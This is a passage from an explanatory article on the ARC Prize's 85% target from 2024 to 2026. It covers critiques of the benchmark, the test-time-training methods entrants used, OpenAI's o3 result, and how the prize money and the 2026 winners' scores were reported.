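The calculation assumes that entrants knew nothing about the sample. In December 2024 the organisers conceded that this was doubtful. All four contests had used the same private set, unchanged since 2019. ARC Prize put the total number of submissions so far "on the order of 10,000", which looks low, since it counted 17,789 entries for 2024 alone in the same announcement.

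Teams learned a little about the hidden tasks from each score. Suppose a team adds a routine for completing symmetrical patterns and its score rises from 40 to 43. The team can infer that about three of the hidden tasks involve such patterns, and spend its next week on variations of the routine. Over thousands of submissions, programs can become fitted to the 100 hidden tasks without getting better at new ones. Nobody has measured the size of this effect. From 2025, separate hidden sets for the live leaderboard and the prizes reduced it.

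Chollet and colleagues also disclosed that the 2020 entries had together solved 49% of the private tasks, although no single entry had solved much more than 20%. All of these entries used some form of brute-force program search. The organisers concluded that a large part of the set was of little use for measuring general intelligence.

They also wrote that someone could have scored 49% in 2020 by combining all the entries. This is probably an overstatement, because a combined program would have many candidate answers to each puzzle and could submit only two, so it would also need a way to pick the right ones.

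The methods of 2020 had collectively solved 49% of the tasks, which weakens low scores as evidence of progress more than high ones. A program that solved all 49 of these tasks would still need 36 of the other 51, or 71% of them, to reach 85%. Reaching 85% would have been real evidence of progress beyond the 2020 methods, since they had solved none of those 51. A score of 55.5%, however, is only 6.5 points above their combined 49%.

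### Whether an AGI would have to pass

Knoop said beating the puzzles was necessary for AGI but not sufficient. He argued that it was necessary because the puzzles reproduce the problem of general intelligence in a very small form.

People are the standard example of general intelligence, but the average online worker solved about 60% of the public evaluation tasks in two attempts. Many of those workers would presumably have missed an 85% target. If they count as generally intelligent, a score of 85% cannot be necessary for general intelligence.

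The best answer is LeGris and colleagues' distinction between performance and competence. People paid $10 may do well below what they can when they try, and the two private-set testers show how well people can do. A program does not get bored, so it is reasonable to hold it to the standard of an attentive person. By that standard, the claim is plausible for the puzzles themselves.

Entries for the prize had to run on Kaggle's single P100 GPU within 12 hours. A system that could learn any job as fast as a person, but needed a data centre to run, would have failed. Chollet's definition of intelligence includes efficiency, but it doesn't imply that particular chip or time limit.

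It is easier to show that a pass would not be sufficient, because a program can reach a right answer through a wrong rule. In the invented puzzle with the green loops, a program might have concluded that it should fill any green shape of at least eight cells. If the open U had seven cells, this rule would fit all three examples. It would also give the right answer to the test if the broken loop had fewer than eight cells. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) argues that most AI studies overlook this problem because they report accuracy and assume that it reflects the underlying ability. The paper compares reasoning models with people on ConceptARC, a related set of puzzles organised around basic concepts.

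A hidden test set does not fully rule out the effects of preparation, because a model that has never seen the tasks may still benefit from having trained on much similar material. In its report on the 2025 season, ARC Prize said that the performance of the leading reasoning models still depended on how much relevant knowledge they had absorbed in training, and it called the resulting distortion knowledge-dependent overfitting.

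### Mitchell's criticism and the organisers' answer

Mitchell compared heavy trial and error on ARC to computer chess. Computers play well by examining enormous numbers of moves, while strong human players examine few because they recognise the kind of position they are in. Mitchell thought the better a solver is at abstraction, the less it needs to search. By that standard, a program that reached 85% through heavy search would have won the money without showing the ability that made the puzzles interesting. Mitchell suspected that MindsAI's rise from 34% to 43% by the summer of 2024 came largely from more computing.

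The organisers accepted much of this. Chollet and colleagues wrote that any method based on search can score higher with more computing, so a score is meaningful only when reported with the computing budget used to achieve it. The Kaggle limits already fixed that budget for the prize. For ARC-AGI-2, the organisers designed tasks to resist brute force, for example by making several rules interact.

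Mitchell also proposed changing the hidden tasks continually, so that nobody could aim at a fixed set. The organisers did this only in part, replacing the set for 2025 but using ARC-AGI-2 again in 2026.

### Whether success on puzzles carries over to useful work

Other critics told Knoop on the first day that beating ARC would not matter, because AI had already mastered chess, go and poker and little of practical value had followed. Knoop replied for ARC Prize that a solution would resemble the discovery of the transformer. Researchers would still have to build on it and scale it up, he said, but the method would be general.

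He also claimed that the biggest obstacle to using AI at work was that people could not trust it, because it made things up and was inconsistent. He argued that a solution to ARC would "at a minimum" remove this obstacle, since it would apply core knowledge to unfamiliar tasks with exact accuracy.

This does not follow from the target he set. A system could win the grand prize while getting 15% of the puzzles wrong, and few businesses would leave such a system unsupervised. The puzzles also come with worked examples, so a program can test a proposed rule before it answers. Most work offers no such check. Someone drafting a contract, for example, has no worked examples to test it against.

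The comparison with the transformer is more plausible. ARC Prize noted that the reasoning systems that made progress on ARC-AGI-2 in 2025 also reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad and solved every problem in a major programming contest. So at least one approach that helped with the puzzles was useful well beyond them. But ARC Prize added that such systems work reliably where they have enough relevant knowledge and some way to verify their answers, and mathematics and programming offer both. The programs built around commercial models to improve those models' ARC scores were still specific to the puzzles.

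## What happened to the 85% target from 2024 to 2026

No team reached 85% on the ARC-AGI-1 private set in the 2024 contest, and the organisers then moved to harder puzzles. The best score on those was 24.03% in 2025. Four teams passed 85% in 2026, but the rules no longer reserved the Grand Prize for reaching that score.

| Contest | Private tasks | Machine, for up to 12 hours | Award for reaching 85% | Best prize-winning score |
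|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100 from ARC-AGI-1 | One P100 | $600,000 | 53.5% |
| 2025 | 120 from ARC-AGI-2 | Four L4s | $700,000 | 24.03% |
| 2026 | 120 from ARC-AGI-2 | Four L4s | $150,000 | 91.25% |

### The 2024 contest and test-time training

The first season drew 1,430 teams and 17,789 entries by ARC Prize's final count. MindsAI was ineligible because it had kept its code private, so the ARChitects won with 53.5%. Their score was 31.5 percentage points below the 85% required for the Grand Prize, which went unclaimed.

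Both teams relied on test-time training, in which the program continues to train the model during the scored run, separately for each puzzle, using that puzzle's worked examples as the training data. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* documents the version built by NVARC, the 2025 winners, who followed the ARChitects' design. It works like this:

1. Before entering, the team trains a language model on a large number of puzzles until it can write output grids as text. NVARC's model had about 4 billion parameters and a vocabulary of only 16 tokens, ten of which were colours.
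2. During the run, the program makes 128 versions of a hidden task's worked examples. It combines the eight ways of turning or mirroring a grid with 16 ways of swapping the colours.
3. It trains a small set of extra parameters, called an adapter, to predict the output grids in these versions. It resets the adapter before the next task.
4. It gives the adapted model the test grid in 16 versions. The model writes each answer cell by cell, and the program follows every continuation whose overall probability stays above 20%.
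5. It converts the finished grids back to the original colours and orientation, and calculates how probable the model finds each one in eight new versions. It submits the two grids that combine the highest probability with the most appearances in the search.

In the invented puzzle with the green loops, one version might have red loops that fill with blue, and a U that opens to the left. Colours and directions vary, but closed loops fill in every version, so the training strengthens the connection between being enclosed and being filled. The training material doesn't include the answer to the test grid.

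The 20% cut-off is strict because the probability of a whole grid is the product of the probabilities of its cells. If the model gives the right colour a 99% probability at every cell of a ten-by-ten grid, the correct answer has a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, and the program keeps it. At 98% per cell, the probability falls to 13% and the program discards it. A 20-by-20 grid needs about 99.6% per cell to pass. The cut-off also keeps the search short. The probabilities of all possible grids add up to 100%, so at most four grids can exceed 20% in any one version.

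*Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* also ran NVARC's model on ARC-AGI-2 without test-time training or the search, and had a larger model choose among its answers. This setup scored 10.42%, compared with an average of 28.96% for the full procedure. The experiment removed two components at once, so it can't show how much the training contributed. But Jack Cole's system had fallen to 1 or 2% without this kind of training, which suggests the training matters a great deal.

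The 2024 result supports Chollet's argument at the launch that a model has to adapt to each new problem. It also supports Patel's side, because the model that adapted was a language model, and entrants added the adaptation within months, without a new theory of intelligence.

### OpenAI passes 85% outside the contest

On 20 December 2024, two weeks after its post about the contest winners, ARC Prize published on its blog the results of testing a preview of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model that writes a long chain of thought before it answers. On the 100 semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1, o3 scored 75.7% with six samples per task, at roughly $20 a task, and 87.5% with 1,024 samples per task.

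o3's larger setting used 172 times as much computing as the smaller one. ARC Prize did not publish its cost at the time, but at the smaller setting's price per unit of computing, it would have been about $3,400 a task. ARC Prize later estimated it at about $4,500. A Kaggle run in 2024 cost about ten cents a task, so o3 passed 85% with a budget per task tens of thousands of times larger.

The result was not eligible for a prize because the score came from the semi-private set after the contest had closed, and OpenAI had not released the model's weights or code. The ARC-AGI-Pub leaderboard offered no prizes, and the 87.5% run cost far more than even that leaderboard allowed.

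With 100 tasks, a score of 87.5% has a 95% confidence interval of about 80% to 93%, so o3 might not have passed 85% on another set of the same kind. But the jump from the previous top score of 53.6% on ARC-AGI-Pub was much too large to be luck.

o3 took six months to pass the 80% that Chollet had told Patel would change his mind. But he had excluded models trained to anticipate the test, and OpenAI had trained o3 on three-quarters of the public training tasks, so Chollet could have said that the condition was not met. This would have been a thin excuse, since Chollet had published those tasks for training and the hidden tasks use different rules. In the event, he called the result a genuine breakthrough. He still denied that o3 was AGI, because it failed some very easy puzzles. ARC Prize (2025) later described reasoning systems as a technology "on par with the invention of LLMs".

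Costs then fell quickly. In December 2025, ARC Prize verified that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 tasks at $11.64 a task, nearly 400 times cheaper than ARC Prize's estimate for o3. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 98% two months later. Commercial models can therefore score well above 85% on the original kind of puzzle, but none of these runs met the conditions of the 2024 prize.

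### The same percentage on harder puzzles

For 2025 the organisers moved the 85% rule to ARC-AGI-2 and raised the Grand Prize to $700,000. The new puzzles were meant to require skills that the old ones seldom did, such as applying several interacting rules at once, working through steps that depend on each other, changing the rule according to a cue in the grid, and reading symbols that have a meaning only within that puzzle. For example, a strip of coloured cells at the edge might show how the shapes elsewhere should change.

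The ARChitects' results show how much harder this was. They won with 53.5% in 2024 but came second with 16.5% in 2025, despite the larger machine and a redesigned system. Their new model used masked diffusion, in which a model starts from a grid of hidden cells and fills them in over several passes. Their earlier model had written the grid one cell after another.

The contest ran from 26 March to 3 November and drew 1,455 teams, about as many as the year before. NVARC, a team from the chipmaker Nvidia, won with 24.03%, or about 29 of the 120 tasks. ARC Prize put the winning entry's cost at $0.20 a task. The team received $25,000, and the Grand Prize again went unclaimed.

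NVIDIA attributes the result to synthetic puzzles and test-time training. The team used open-weight language models to write new ARC-style puzzles in stages, then trained much smaller models on them. According to *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, NVARC's 4-billion-parameter model trained on 3.26 million samples made from 104,539 puzzles, about 90% of them synthetic.

This was a smaller version of the shortcut that Chollet had called cheating at the launch, though the rules allowed it. NVARC's score suggests that ARC-AGI-2 resisted the shortcut fairly well, since NVARC solved only a quarter of the hidden puzzles even with more than 100,000 practice puzzles.

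Later experiments in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* suggest that more practice of this sort would not have helped much. Further training on about 1,150 real ARC puzzles raised the average score of NVARC's model from 28.96% to 31.72%. When the training also included 95,993 puzzles from a new generator, the model scored 28.61%, no better than before the further training. But a better generator might have helped more, because the generated puzzles differed from real ones in obvious ways. Their outputs were usually much smaller than their inputs, and every input had the same kind of colour key.

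The $50,000 prize for the best paper was twice NVARC's award. It went to Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau for a network with just 7 million parameters, trained from scratch on ARC data, which solved 7.8% of the ARC-AGI-2 public evaluation tasks. The network was closer than the winning program to what the organisers had hoped to encourage in 2024, but its score was far below 85%.

### The 2026 rules

For 2026 the organisers kept ARC-AGI-2 and the same hardware, but divided the contest's $700,000 differently. The eight best scores would share $275,000, from $75,000 for first place to $15,000 for eighth. Another $275,000, still called the Grand Prize, would go to the best write-up of a solution. Judges would mark each write-up from 0 to 5 on six equally weighted criteria, and the award had no minimum score. Reaching 85% now earned a separate $150,000 bonus, which the organisers intended to carry over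 to 2027 if nobody succeeded.

In 2024, $600,000 of the $725,000 that competitors could win, or 83%, depended on the 85% rule, but by 2026 the share had fallen to 21%. Most of the money had gone unpaid in the previous two years, and the new arrangement let the organisers reward a well-explained idea even if it scored 40%. Teams first met the 85% target in 2026, when it was worth less than in either earlier year.

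### Four teams pass 85%

ARC Prize released the results on 4 December 2026. Four teams scored above 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks, according to Paktechstan's news report *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, led with 91.25%, and the research company Tufa Labs came second. Winning solutions are open source and can run offline.

Chen's score of 91.25% on 120 tasks equals 109.5 tasks, 7.5 more than the pass mark of 102. The half task fits a count by task with partial credit for tasks that have two or three test grids, as does NVARC's 24.03%, which works out to 28 tasks plus a half and a third. The 95% confidence interval for Chen's score is about 85% to 95%, so the program very probably solves at least 85% of such puzzles. Members of the public averaged 66% in the organisers' study of ARC-AGI-2.

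Teams had many chances to tune their programs. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, by two entrants, reports 189 runs, and the scores from identical runs of their small model had a standard deviation of 1.94 points. A team that submits the same program often enough will eventually get an unusually high score by luck. But the live leaderboard used the semi-private tasks, so teams could not choose a program because it got lucky on the private tasks, as they could have in 2024.

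### Who was paid what

The published rules promised the $150,000 bonus to "the first eligible solution" at 85%, but Paktechstan reports that the four teams shared it, which would be $37,500 each if split evenly. It also describes 85% as the score that unlocked the Grand Prize, although the 2026 rules awarded that prize for a write-up. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) says Chen won the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize and links the win to the score.

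Judging by the amounts, Chen probably won the Grand Prize, for the write-up, and probably shared the bonus, which helps to reconcile these accounts. Paktechstan puts Chen's total at roughly $450,000 across the score and paper awards. First place, the Grand Prize and the whole bonus would have come to $500,000, which is more than that total. With a quarter of the bonus they come to $387,500, and the remaining $60,000 or so could be from a paper award or from the separate contest on ARC-AGI-3, where Chen came second.

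The organisers were entitled to divide the grand prize among teams because ARC Prize reserved the right to issue more or fewer awards than announced, in keeping with the spirit of the prize. Sharing was also easier to defend than rewarding the first team to reach the target. Entrants had to publish their solutions before they received their official private scores, so nobody could have known during the season which team had reached it first.

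Paktechstan reports that the number of papers rose to 708 from 90 in 2024, but 90 was the figure for 2025. The 2024 contest had 47 papers. Paktechstan's figures for the money are also best treated as approximate.

### How programs got so much better on the same machine

The best private score rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year without any increase in the hardware allowance. Neither news report explains how Chen's program works. Paktechstan credits the year's overall progress to symbolic reasoning and adaptation during the run, but doesn't say how much of either Chen used.

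The clearest evidence about what changed comes from *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, whose entrants tried three open-weight models on the contest machine. These are their scores on the semi-private tasks:

| Model | Main method | Score |
|---|---|---|
| NVARC's 4-billion-parameter model, with further training | Test-time training | 33.06% on average |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Long reasoning, followed by a program | 44.03% |
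| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Long reasoning, with a tool that checks programs | 56.67% |

The two Qwen models are general reasoning models of the kind o3 introduced, and they work out a rule in words before giving an answer. In the entrants' procedure for Qwen3.8-27B, the model also writes a Python program for the rule, and the solver runs it on the worked examples. If the program reproduces them all, its output for the test grid becomes a second answer. Greenblatt's 2024 system used the same check, but it had GPT-4o write about 5,000 programs per puzzle. By 2026, a downloadable model could reason well enough to need far fewer programs.

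Qwen3.8-27B started at 26.81%, and most of its improvement came from better use of the 12 hours. In an offline test, between 42% and 86% of answers were right when the model finished reasoning on its own, depending on length, but only 8% were right when the program cut the reasoning short. Letting the model reason for longer left some test grids without an answer, and in one such run the score fell to 18.89%. The entrants therefore gave every grid one long attempt before giving any grid a second. They also trained the model on 1,036 of its own correct solutions, but this accounted for less of the gain.

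With Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the problem was memory. The model has 125 billion parameters but uses only about 6 billion for any one token, because each layer consists of 512 small networks called experts and only a few are used at a time. This makes it fast, but all the experts take up memory. The entrants removed the less useful ones until 296 remained in each layer. This and some changes to how the model stored its working data left room for 3.6 times as many tokens in memory, so the program could work on more puzzles at once.

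Even with these methods, the entrants scored almost 35 points below Chen. Differences between the semi-private and private sets probably explain little of this gap, since ARC Prize had matched their difficulty to within a point. Chen must have found a much better model or a much better way of using one.

Both small models and large reasoning models improved. Paktechstan reports that a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the live leaderboard. That is well above NVARC's winning score a year earlier, and the model is about one-fiftieth the size of NVARC's.

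The 85% target on these puzzles is now of little use to ARC Prize. The organization is developing ARC-AGI-4 to test whether AI can come up with new ideas rather than apply known ones, and hopes to launch it in early 2027. The $700,000 Grand Prize for ARC-AGI-3 remains unclaimed.
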